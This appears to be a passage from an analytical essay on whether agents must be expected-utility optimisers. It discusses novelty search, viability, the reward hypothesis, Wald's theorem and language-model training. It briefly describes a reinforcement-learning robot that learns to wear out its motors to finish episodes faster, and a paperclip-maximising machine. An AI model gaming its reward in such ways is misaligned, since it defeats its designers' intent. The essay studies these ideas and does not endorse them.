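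The voices' beliefs can also collapse into one. In the main version of the theory, all the voices share one model of how the world produces observations. If each voice could hold any belief, they would all have their lowest free energy at the same one, the exact answer given by Bayes' rule. That belief would include both peaks in Shaw's first example, and the penalty between identical voices would be zero, so F_poly would have a unique optimum. The voices in the example can differ because each holds a simpler belief centred on one place. Several simple voices are a sensible way to approximate the full answer for an agent that can't represent two peaks at once, but this is close to the resource-rational argument for using limited computation well. A version in which each voice has its own model of the world avoids the collapse. Even so, according to the supplement to Shaw's paper, polyphonic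 active inference keeps the goal of minimising free energy and changes only how the system is organised.

Shaw's other idea, viability, departs further from optimisation. A system is viable if it stays within the limits it needs to keep functioning, a standard that Shaw takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. In symbols, the viable states are

V = { x : g_r(x) ≤ 0 for every r }

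where each g_r is one limit, for example on energy or on uncertainty. No state inside V counts as better than any other. The standard resembles Simon's separate aspiration levels, except that it applies to the whole course of a system's life and not to a single choice.

Judging agents by viability can rank them differently from judging them by an average score. Suppose two animals both have an ideal water level of 5 and die if it falls below 2. Over 1,000 steps, one animal's level is always 4, so its average distance from the ideal is 1. The other's would stay at 5 except for 20 steps at 1, for an average distance of 0.08. The second animal does far better by the kind of average that Dulberg and colleagues used, but it would die when its level fell to 1. However, a designer could add a very large penalty for crossing the limit, and an optimiser would then avoid crossing it too.

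Shaw sketches how an agent might use such limits. It would loosen the coupling between its voices and explore when it was well inside them, then tighten the coupling and act more decisively as it approached one. A thirsty animal, for example, would stop investigating new places and go straight to the river it knew. This gives an agent a reason to be pluralist at some times and single-minded at others, which a fixed minimum weight does not. Shaw describes the paddle's behaviour in the Pong example as viable rather than optimal, but he doesn't say what would have counted as failure. Viability is a plausible standard, but nobody has yet applied it to his system in an experiment. That would require specifying the limits and testing whether polyphonic agents stay within them longer than single-model agents do.

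## Diversity in place of an objective when the future is unknown

Shaw's paddle kept tracking the ball after the ball reversed because some of its voices already used assumptions that suited the new motion. If a second ball had appeared, no voice would have had a hypothesis that fitted. Knight's uncertainty includes surprises like this, which are harder to handle than cases where only the probabilities are missing.

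Savage's formula calculates the value of an act by adding one term for each possible state of the world. The woman at Ellsberg's urn didn't know the probability of black, but she knew that the ball would be red, black or yellow, and what each bet would pay. A credal set can replace a missing probability, but it can't make up for a state that nobody has listed, because the sum has no term for that state.

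An agent could add a state called "something else" and give it a probability of 5 per cent. It would then need to know what each act would lead to in that state, which the label doesn't specify. If it gave every act the same value there, that value would cancel out, and the agent would rank its acts as if nothing unforeseen could happen. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on a related difficulty: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

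Some policies still cope with unforeseen events better than others. An aircraft that carries more fuel than its journey needs costs slightly more to fly on an ordinary day, but it can survive many kinds of trouble, including kinds its operator never thought of.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning make such events invisible, especially the assumption that the agent will work in the same world it trained in. Suppose an agent has learned from thousands of mushrooms which combinations of cap size and thickness are safe to eat. It then finds a new species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. Its neural network will probably classify the mushroom as edible, although the sensible choice is to leave it alone.

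A program might detect that the mushroom is new, but it would still have to know what to do. Refusing unfamiliar ones is a good rule for mushrooms, but a car that stopped for everything unfamiliar on a motorway would cause accidents.

The discount factor γ limits how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a disaster with a penalty of 10,000 counts for only about 0.4 now. Training also usually divides experience into separate episodes. If a robot starts each episode in perfect condition, wearing out its motors doesn't affect later episodes, so it may learn to do so to finish slightly faster.

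Another gap appears when a company releases many copies of one policy. If one self-driving car fails in a rare kind of weather, hundreds may fail on the same day. A training score that averages over individual cars doesn't measure this risk, just as the average number of offspring in Brennan and Lo's valley didn't measure the risk that one storm could wipe out every nest.

Researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. In robust reinforcement learning, they vary the environment or add noise during training, but they have to decide what to vary. In meta-learning, they train an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn. But if the tasks all come from one fixed collection, the agent can do well without learning anything of a new kind, because it can work out which familiar task it faces and apply a solution it has practised.

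Preparing for the wrong risks can make things worse. Before the 2007 financial crisis, lenders assumed that large numbers of risky mortgages would not default at the same time. The better they optimised under that assumption, the more they stood to lose if it was false.

Some of these complaints are more serious than others. A designer can raise γ or lengthen the episodes, although both make learning harder. But no value of γ will prepare an agent for an event that its training environment can't produce.

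### Diversify and filter

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Engineers collect problems, add variations they think might occur, train one policy until it stops improving, and release it into a changing world. The alternative, diversify-and-filter, keeps many different solutions going, drops those that fail when something unexpected happens, and makes new variants of the survivors. Lehman and colleagues think evolution, markets and science largely work this way.

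Suppose engineers keep ten robots that each reach the same room by a different route, although on an ordinary day they seem to need only the fastest. If someone locks a door, the robots that relied on it fail, but the engineers can build the next ten from the rest without having anticipated the locked door.

According to Lehman and colleagues, four conditions together make evolution good at this. One is an open search space, in which almost any part of an organism can change, including how it learns. Toads follow a simple rule, snapping at small moving things and avoiding large ones, while mammals have several elaborate ways of learning what to fear. In machine learning, the learning algorithm usually stays the same. When deep Q-learning, a popular method, turned out to overestimate the value of actions, human researchers had to find and fix the fault.

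Diversification also has to continue. In most evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate the best solutions in a population, it soon stops because all the solutions compete with each other and the population converges on similar ones.

The organisms' adaptations also have to create new situations for other organisms, so that no designer has to think up the surprises. When trees grew taller, their high branches became food for giraffes. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted species, such as early jawed fish, helped drive them to extinction.

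The last condition is that persistence is the filter. A lineage that dies out at any time has failed, however well it did before. The coelacanth, a fish that has lasted 400 million years, has done well by this test so far.

Lehman and colleagues cite zebra mussels as evidence that the process works. The mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. They spread quickly, displaced native species and clogged water pipes, although their ancestors had had no chance to adapt to those lakes. But people notice invasive species because they succeed, so measuring how robust organisms are would also require counting the species that arrived and died.

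The filter also works by letting failures happen, which is a serious drawback for engineers. Car makers can't let bad drivers crash until only good ones are left. They could do the filtering in a simulator, but then they would have to program the surprises. Lehman and colleagues suggest training varied policies on ordinary conditions and testing them on rare cases that people or language models think up. They admit that training on imagined cases is still a form of anticipation. They have more hope for simulated worlds in which many digital creatures evolve together, but know of no one who has tested whether such creatures cope better with the unforeseen.

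### Novelty search

The novelty search algorithm puts part of this idea into practice. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) observes that an objective can mislead a search. For example, pulling your fingers apart tightens a woven finger trap, so you have to push them together to get free. Similarly, a program that rewards a two-legged robot for falling as far forward as possible may never discover walking.

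Novelty search ignores the objective and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The designer first chooses how to describe behaviour, for example by where a robot ends up. The program keeps an archive of past robots whose behaviour was unusual when they appeared. It then gives each new robot x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots whose behaviour is most like that of x, taken from the archive and the current population. The robots with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations, and any robot whose score passes a threshold joins the archive. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

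In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley measured how different two robots were by the squared distance between their final positions. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7. A robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours scores about 122, so it is more likely to reproduce, even if it is further from the goal. As its descendants fill that part of the maze, scores there fall and the search shifts to other parts.

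A small neural network steered each robot, which could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The networks began very simple, and mutations gradually added connections. In the hard maze, several dead ends lead close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two other ways of choosing which networks reproduced, by how close the robot finished to the goal and at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze:

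| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

A later passage in the same paper says that rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded four times in the hard maze, not three, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000.

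The last row shows the method's main weakness. Once two outer walls were gone, a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, which taught it nothing about mazes. Describing behaviour in more detail didn't cause the same trouble. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, giving behaviour 400 dimensions, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They suggest this is because the search tries simple networks first, and aimless, chaotic routes usually need complicated ones. So a large behaviour space is a problem mainly when it offers endless easy ways to be different that are irrelevant to the task.

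Novelty search also depends on how the designer chooses to describe behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite parts of the maze could have the same description. Describing robots by their final position worked better, but that choice reflects the designer's knowledge that the task is to reach a place.

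The objective in these experiments was also poor. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would have had no misleading dead ends, though the designer would have needed to know the route. The results therefore show that a reasonable-looking objective can be worse than none, but not that every objective is.

They are also weak evidence about an unknown future, because the robots evolved and succeeded in the same maze. In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) moved successful robots to a new maze and measured how much of it they covered. They concluded that the robots had learned general exploration skills. But a new maze is a mild surprise compared with those Lehman and colleagues have in mind.

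### Goals that form during interaction

Novelty search needs no goal, but it still needs a designer to define what counts as behaviour and where the robot ends and the maze begins. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, want a theory that assumes neither. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it assumes that the agent, the environment and the goals already exist. They argue that intelligence begins earlier, in the process that forms an agent and gives it problems to solve.

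Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it would be absurd to make the definition fully general by giving the agent a universal goal that included every possible goal, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of those goals would harm others. An agent needs a limited point of view before it can act intelligently, and it acquires this gradually. They describe agents that meet without knowing each other's goals, and whose goals take shape as they interact. For example, two strangers might start a long train journey with no plans involving each other and agree to start a business before they get off.

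Weinbaum and Veitas call this process open-ended intelligence. They describe it as sense-making, in which a system comes to distinguish objects, itself and what matters to it. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, since nothing it says is clear at first.

A defender of the standard view can accept that goals develop and still measure how well an agent pursues them once it has them. The strangers on the train may also have planned their business because of lasting desires, such as for money or company. Weinbaum and Veitas are also wrong to say that the standard definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. In Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment can respond to everything the agent has done, so it can include other agents that learn, if a computer could calculate their behaviour.

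The harder problem for open-ended intelligence is that it doesn't yet predict anything. Weinbaum and Veitas say the concept can never be stated clearly. The idea identifies a real gap, since Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't explain where goals come from, but an engineer can't use it to tell whether one system has more open-ended intelligence than another.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the stronger claim that organisms can do something no algorithm can. Their argument starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. An engine block is meant to power a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. An object's uses depend on the user's goals, abilities and circumstances, which keep changing, so nobody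 can list every use in advance. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block can hold down paper, for example, doesn't tell you that it can crack a coconut.

According to Roli and colleagues, an algorithm can only combine and deduce from the categories its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. If those include hard corners, breakable things and a rule connecting them, a program can work out how to open the coconut, but its designers had already made the discovery. Organisms find such uses for objects without being given the categories first. Roli and colleagues conclude that organisms are not computers, and that no system built from algorithms will ever have truly general intelligence.

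They also consider a robot that learns by trial and error. It might bump into the engine block and discover that the block is hard and sharp, or push it and discover that it slides to the left. The robot has no way of knowing which fact will help with coconuts. If the solution takes several steps and none of them looks like progress, the robot has no gradient to follow and can only rely on luck.

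The hard maze casts doubt on this last step, because it also offered no useful gradient towards the goal, yet novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs. Roli and colleagues could answer that the maze was a closed world in which every position existed from the start. But the result still shows that an algorithm can do better than chance even when its steps don't look like progress.

Even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, an algorithm might still find a new one. Nobody can list every English sentence about engine blocks either, because there is no limit to their length, yet a simple program could eventually produce any one of them. Roli and colleagues would say that such a program couldn't tell which sentences were worth having. Their argument then depends less on whether the uses can be listed than on whether an algorithm can judge which ones are relevant.

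Roli and colleagues trace relevance to the way organisms build and repair themselves. An organism can die, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas an algorithm's goals come from its designers. One could object that animals didn't choose to need water either. Roli and colleagues reply that an organism's needs arise from its own continuing activity. This is a real difference between a crow and a chess program, but it doesn't explain why only a system that maintains itself could discover that an engine block can be used to crack coconuts.

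The most direct challenge to Roli and colleagues' conclusion is a thought experiment. If a computer could simulate a crow's brain, body and surroundings accurately enough, the simulated crow would improvise tools as the real one does. They have to deny that such a simulation is possible. They need independent evidence for this denial, because organisms exceeding what computers can do is the claim they set out to prove.

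*How Organisms Come to Know the World* responds to some objections. One is that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified, and the paper replies that people still choose the data and the measure of success. Another is that programs often surprise us, and it replies that a surprising chess move still follows from the rules. The paper also says that an AI system's actions depend entirely on its inputs and don't arise from the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model has plenty of history in its trained weights and in the text it is currently working with. That is a good answer about memory, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the language model.

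*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) restates the contrast as one between large and small worlds. An organism in a large world has scarce and sometimes misleading information, and most of its problems are poorly defined. An algorithm supposedly sees everything in its small world. Taken literally, that is false, since a poker program can't see its opponent's cards. The claim about poorly defined problems is more plausible, and Jaeger has continued to defend a version of it. In July 2026, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* presented the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between living things and AI.

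### Testing the critique

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that it seemed exceedingly ambitious to train a driving policy only in the United States and use it in the United Kingdom without retraining. Human drivers manage this, though not comfortably. A fair test would freeze the American policy, put the car on British roads with a safety driver, and compare how often the safety driver had to step in there and in the United States. Only results like these could show whether the claim still holds in 2026. A robotaxi service in London would not be enough to refute the claim, because a company that first collects British data is using anticipate-and-train.

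Even a successful transfer would be an imperfect test of their larger argument, because left-hand driving in Britain is a known possibility that an engineer could prepare for without collecting any British data.

ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test how well a system acquires unfamiliar skills, offers clearer evidence. Lehman and colleagues noted that language models had done poorly on it until recently, and thought this fitted their account. That changed in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on the first version of the test using a great deal of computation, as Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

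That result counts against the idea that systems built by anticipate-and-train can't work out new tasks on the spot. It also weakens one of the examples that Lehman and colleagues relied on, though they had called the failures of current models a moving target. But ARC's puzzles are surprising only within limits, because developers know roughly what to expect and can prepare for it, and a puzzle doesn't change in response to the system solving it. A closer test would put one highly trained system and a varied, evolving population of systems into a world that other agents kept changing, and see which lasted longer if nobody retrained the single system.

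## Whether these models are optimisation under another description

A defender of the optimising agent can answer any pluralist model by saying that a system always maximises something, whatever it does. If this reply succeeds, a pluralist model is just a roundabout description of an optimiser.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for finding the something, though he notes that he wasn't the first to use it. Take an agent's policy, the rule that fixes its action a after every possible history h of what it has seen and done. Then define

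U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot makes two turns in a corridor, and its policy is to go left at the first and right at the second, whatever happened before.

| Path | Score at first turn | Score at second turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

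The robot's own path has the highest total, so the robot maximises U. But suppose the corridor has a third turn, and an observer has seen the robot at only these two. One function that fits her observations gives 1 to going left at the third turn, another gives 1 to going right, and she has no reason to favour either. So she can use the recipe to say what the robot maximises only after she has seen what it does.

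The same method works for a robot that only twitches, and for one that always takes the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. Shah concludes that you can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, but how much depends on what counts as an outcome. A commenter on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an online essay, describes an agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If its moves reveal preferences between states, no utility function fits, because B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. If the outcomes are whole histories, a function that rewards going round the circle fits. A theorist who redefines the outcomes after seeing the behaviour can always find a function that fits.

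The recipe also requires a deterministic policy, so it fails for a robot that goes left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so no utility function over histories can make this mixture better than both always going left and always going right. The closest fit gives both turns a score of 1, but that function fits equally well a robot that decides by tossing a fair coin. A defender could instead give the robot's own policy a score of 1 and every other policy 0, but that is no longer expected utility theory.

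### What a useful description adds

Suppose you watch a taxi driver make fifty turns on her way to the airport. You could list all fifty, or you could say that she wants to get there quickly. The second description is shorter, and it also lets you predict what she will do if a bridge is closed.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns the first of these advantages into a measure, called telos:

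telos = (behaviour complexity + C) − utility complexity

Behaviour complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's behaviour. Utility complexity is the length of the shortest program for a utility function that the behaviour maximises, plus the information needed to pick out this behaviour from others that maximise the same function. Without that added information, utility complexity would be very low for any behaviour, because all behaviour maximises a function that gives everything a value of zero, and the program for that function is very short. C is the fixed extra program length needed to turn a description of behaviour into a utility function by a recipe like Shah's.

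A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because describing its goal, which is to give the right answer to each sum, takes as long as describing its behaviour. The essay puts a machine that will do anything to make more paperclips at the other extreme, and people somewhere in between.

The measure can't grow as large as the essay suggests, though. A program that combined the paperclip goal with a general method of planning would reproduce the machine's behaviour. So the shortest description of the behaviour exceeds the description of the goal by at most the length of the planning method. Prediction is a better test than length alone. Attributing a goal to the taxi driver is justified because the resulting prediction about the bridge could have been wrong.

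### Wald's complete class theorem

A more serious argument for optimisation comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. A decision rule assigns an action, or a random choice of actions, to whatever the agent might observe. The rule's risk is its expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule that no other rule dominates is admissible. According to Wald's complete class theorem, under certain conditions every admissible rule is either a rule that some Bayesian would choose or a limit of such rules.

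Unlike Shah's recipe, the theorem excludes some behaviour, including some that looks sensible. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a coin's next toss from the share of heads so far. After three heads in three tosses, she puts the chance of another head at 100 per cent. If the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability she gave to what happened, a tail would bring an infinite penalty. Adding half a head and half a tail to her count would give 3.5/4 = 87.5 per cent instead, and the penalty would be finite. Any coin that can land either way might produce such a run, so her rule has infinite risk for every such coin. The corrected rule therefore dominates it.

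The theorem also applies to agents without a single probability distribution. In Troffaes's example of a coin of unknown bias, an agent using the worst-case rule chooses act 5 from the six acts. But act 5 is dominated by a mixture of acts 2 and 3 that pays 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the agent may randomise, she chooses this mixture under the same rule. A Bayesian who thinks heads 40 per cent likely could also choose it, because she values acts 2 and 3 at 2.4 each and every other act at less.

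The proof draws a straight line along the edge of a convex set, as in the argument that an efficient coalition becomes a single optimiser. The axes are now an option's average payoffs on heads and on tails, and the slope of the line gives the Bayesian's probabilities. In this example the line is

0.4 × (payoff on heads) + 0.6 × (payoff on tails) = 2.4

and no option lies beyond it.

According to Polson and Zantedeschi, the theorem requires that the agent can randomise, that the sets of states and of decision rules are compact, that the risk is lower semicontinuous, and that the set of achievable risks is closed. Roughly, for any series of better and better rules, the agent must have a usable rule that is at least as good as the limit of the series. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) adds that Wald had to assume a strong form of continuity. With finitely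 many states and no infinite losses, the theorem can be stated without limits.

What the theorem takes as given matters more for pluralist models than these conditions do. Someone must supply the loss function, so a woman with two careers she hasn't ranked can't use the theorem to decide what to count as a loss. Someone must also list the possible states, so the theorem doesn't cover Knight's deeper surprises. The theorem also guarantees a suitable prior for only one problem at a time. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that an agent may follow an admissible rule at every step and still need a different prior for each step. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn is in this position because her two choices require different probabilities of black.

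The theorem therefore gives an agent with a fixed loss function and plenty of computing power a good reason to choose as some Bayesian would. It doesn't imply that an agent has a prior, or that it has enough computing power to calculate with one.

### When goals reduce to a reward

Reinforcement learning requires more than a utility function over histories, because it splits the value of a history into rewards for single moments. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which assumptions the hypothesis requires.

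They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. To the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern they add one of their own, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same event t comes before either of two histories. The axiom requires the gap in value between those histories to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

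u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t · h means event t followed by history h. If a wait for a bus has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, then evenings worth 10 and 5 are worth 8 and 3.5 after the wait. The gap has shrunk from 5 to 4.5, and the better evening is still better. Someone who prefers a hot meal to a walk, unless she has just had a hot meal, violates the axiom, because the earlier meal reverses her preference.

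She can still have a reward if it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues show that the other four axioms are then enough. The reward for an event is simply the amount by which it raises the utility of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

Over time, these differences add up to the utility of the whole history, but an agent would need a complete memory to compute them. The fifth axiom provides a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience.

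Because the theorem is an "if and only if", pluralists can use it too. Incomplete preferences violate its first axiom, so no reward of this kind represents them.

### A task that no reward can express

Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, starting in the first, and lights either a red or a green lamp on each visit. Its designer wants it to use one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, and doesn't mind which goes where. The robot knows only which room it is in. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for each colour in the two rooms, the value of a policy is proportional to

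R₁(colour in room 1) + γ · R₂(colour in room 2)

The values of the two acceptable policies, red then green and green then red, add up to

R₁(red) + R₁(green) + γ · R₂(green) + γ · R₂(red)

The values of the two unacceptable policies, with both lamps red or both green, add up to the same four terms as the values of the two acceptable policies. So the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks.

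Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used a task with this structure as an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. Another example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

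If the designer lets the robot remember the last lamp it lit, a reward of 1 for every change of colour works. So the result limits what a reward can express for a given description of the robot's situation, and a designer who foresees the difficulty can change the description.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard. They note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. Since training seldom finds the best policy, they require the reward to rank all policies as the goal does. They prove that a goal built from several rewards then reduces to one reward only if it is a weighted sum of them, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. A goal that gives one reward strict priority can't be reduced this way, except in degenerate cases. The same is true of goals that maximise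 the lowest reward, count how many rewards reach a threshold, or maximise one reward while keeping another above a limit.

Some goals are about what an agent could do, such as a robot always being able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way as this goal. But to write that reward, the designer must first work out which places the robot could return from. Those places differ from one building to the next, so no single reward works in every environment.

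Goals like these can still involve optimisation. An agent might score each policy by the lower of its food and water totals and pick the policy with the highest score, so it would prefer 4 of each to 9 of one and 1 of the other. This agent has a single objective, even though no Markov reward expresses it. Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* therefore makes a good case against Sutton's claim about rewards, but not against optimisation itself.

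Bowling and colleagues would answer that the goals in question violate an axiom. Imagine a self-driving taxi that must earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at zero or above:

| Plan | Expected fares | Expected safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of A or C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of B or C | 5 | 0 |

The taxi prefers A to B because B is not safe enough. Mixing each with C reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether such a preference counts as a proper goal. Engineers set limits like this all the time, so it seems odd to say that they don't have a proper goal.

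### What does the maximising

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the maximising is supposed to happen in a single act, a whole policy, a subagent, the designer's training objective, or a lineage over many generations. Maximising at one of these levels doesn't guarantee maximising at another. The woman who forgets her good visits to the gym maximises expected utility by her own estimate every day, but the resulting policy is worse than going daily. An animal that nests on the plateau doesn't maximise its expected number of offspring, but its lineage grows as fast as any can. Thornley's gridworld agents choose the length of their runs at random because they were trained to do so with a single numerical objective.

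| Model | Assumption it drops | Where something is still maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's rule for unranked goals | A single ranking | Each permitted act is best under some weighting of the goals, but no one weighting covers every choice |
| POST agents trained with DReST | A complete ranking | The training objective, and the agent's results within a run of given length |
| Worst-case expected utility | A single probability distribution | The act, by its lowest expected utility |
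| Maximality and Bewley's rule | A single distribution and a complete ranking | Nowhere in general |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A single distribution | The policy, by its lowest value |
| Satisficing | The search for the best option | Nowhere, unless something tunes the aspiration level |
| Resource rationality | Unlimited thinking | The choice of heuristic or representation |
| Quantilizers | A single best action | The policy, within a limit on how far it may depart from trusted behaviour |
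| The absent-minded driver | A single best action | The policy |
| Brennan and Lo's animals | A single best action for each individual | The lineage's growth rate |
| Coalitional agency | A single set of beliefs and goals | Each subagent, and the whole if its members can share beliefs and enforce deals |
| Modular reinforcement learning | A single reward | Each module's reward, and the act, by the modules' summed estimates |
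| Polyphonic intelligence | A single surviving hypothesis | Each voice's free energy and, in part, F_poly |
| Novelty search | A fixed objective | The selection of parents, by a score that changes as the archive fills |

Most of these models move optimisation to another level instead of removing it. The clearest exceptions are maximality and Bewley's rule, satisficing with an untuned standard, and, to a lesser degree, Levi's rule. These exceptions share a drawback in that they often predict only that the agent will do one of several things.

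Finding an optimiser at one level is weak evidence of optimisers at other levels. For example, DReST maximises a number, but that isn't evidence of whether the trained agent ranks long runs against short ones.

### Is there one thing called agency?

Some critics think this question depends on the mistaken assumption that agency is a natural kind, a category that matches a real division in the world, as gold does. They think agency is more like "weed", a useful category that groups plants by what gardeners want. Ants, people and firms all maintain boundaries, process information and steer towards results, but to different degrees and in different combinations. If the critics are right, these agents need not all be imperfect versions of one ideal, the expected utility maximiser.

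The usual reply is that a concept can predict well without being a natural kind. Evolution and reinforcement learning both favour systems that reach certain results despite obstacles, which explains why the features of agency often occur together. This is a good argument that many systems have goals, but a much weaker argument that each has a complete ranking of outcomes and a single probability distribution.

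A related view is that organisms execute adaptations and don't pursue a utility function. The toad's rule of snapping at small moving things helped its ancestors eat well, but the toad itself needn't have the goal of eating well. If someone kept rolling inedible pellets past it, a toad that only followed the rule would keep snapping, while one that had the goal would learn to stop.

Saying that the toad maximises how faithfully it follows its adaptations is another use of Shah's recipe. Defenders can better answer that some organisms reach old goals by new means. A hungry traveller in a foreign city can order dinner on a telephone, which no inherited routine could have covered, though she may also eat far more sugar than is good for her. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* is probably right to place people between the calculator and the paperclip machine, but it has no measurements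 to support this.

The essay also suggests that intelligence and telos are mostly independent, so engineers could build systems that reason well without wanting anything. Its evidence is that different parts of the human brain handle abstract thought and reward. This evidence is weak because the two parts work together in people, and the essay doesn't say how well either would work alone.

### Telling a pluralist agent from an optimiser

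An experimenter can still tell many of these agents apart by what they do, provided that she decides beforehand what counts as an outcome. With the outcomes fixed, an expected utility maximiser and a pluralist agent should respond differently to several tests:

| Test | Expected utility maximiser | Pluralist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly improve one of two options between which the agent has no preference | Always takes the improved option | May still take either |
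| Offer the bets on Ellsberg's urn | Choices fit one probability of black | Choices may imply conflicting probabilities |
| Offer a coin toss between two options, for a small fee | Never pays | May pay, to hedge or to be fair |
| Offer the same options after different pasts that don't affect the outcomes | Chooses the same, unless indifferent | May refuse an option worse than one it gave up |
| Mix two options with the same third option | Keeps its preference | May reverse it, as the taxi does |

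No single row is decisive. A maximiser that makes mistakes will sometimes miss a small improvement, but its choices should shift steadily as the improvement grows, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may not respond until the improvement is large. A maximiser might also pay for a coin toss if it expects an opponent to predict its choice. Not every pluralist agent differs from a maximiser on every test. One that follows the worst-case rule may make choices at Ellsberg's urn that fit no single probability and still take every small improvement.

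A stronger test would compare how well the two descriptions predict the woman's choices. The experimenter could record a few hundred of her choices among teaching and boatbuilding jobs, then fit both a single utility function and a set of them to half of those choices. Each model would then predict the other half, as well as new choices among hospital and farm jobs. A large enough set of functions can fit almost anything, so the experimenter should limit both models to the same number of adjustable parameters and count it as a failure when the set permits every option. If the single function still predicted better, the woman's supposed gaps would probably be noise or ignorance. If it kept predicting firm preferences where her choices stayed erratic, even after large changes in pay, the set would describe her better.

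## Whether trained AI systems behave like optimisers

An experimenter could run the same comparison on a language model, the AI system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, to see whether a single utility function predicts its choices. Developers produce language models by optimisation, but the agents trained to choose at random between short and long runs showed that we can't infer from this how the finished model will behave.

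In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If "tea" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent, the model minimises its average penalty by giving the words exactly those probabilities. It then writes by drawing words at random from its predictions, so it writes "coffee" three times in ten. A perfect optimiser of this training objective therefore matches probabilities, like the people who guess heads 75 per cent of the time when a coin is biased to land heads 75 per cent of the time.

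Later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, make well-rewarded answers more likely, but nobody writes a utility function into the model. It still produces a score z for each possible next word, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

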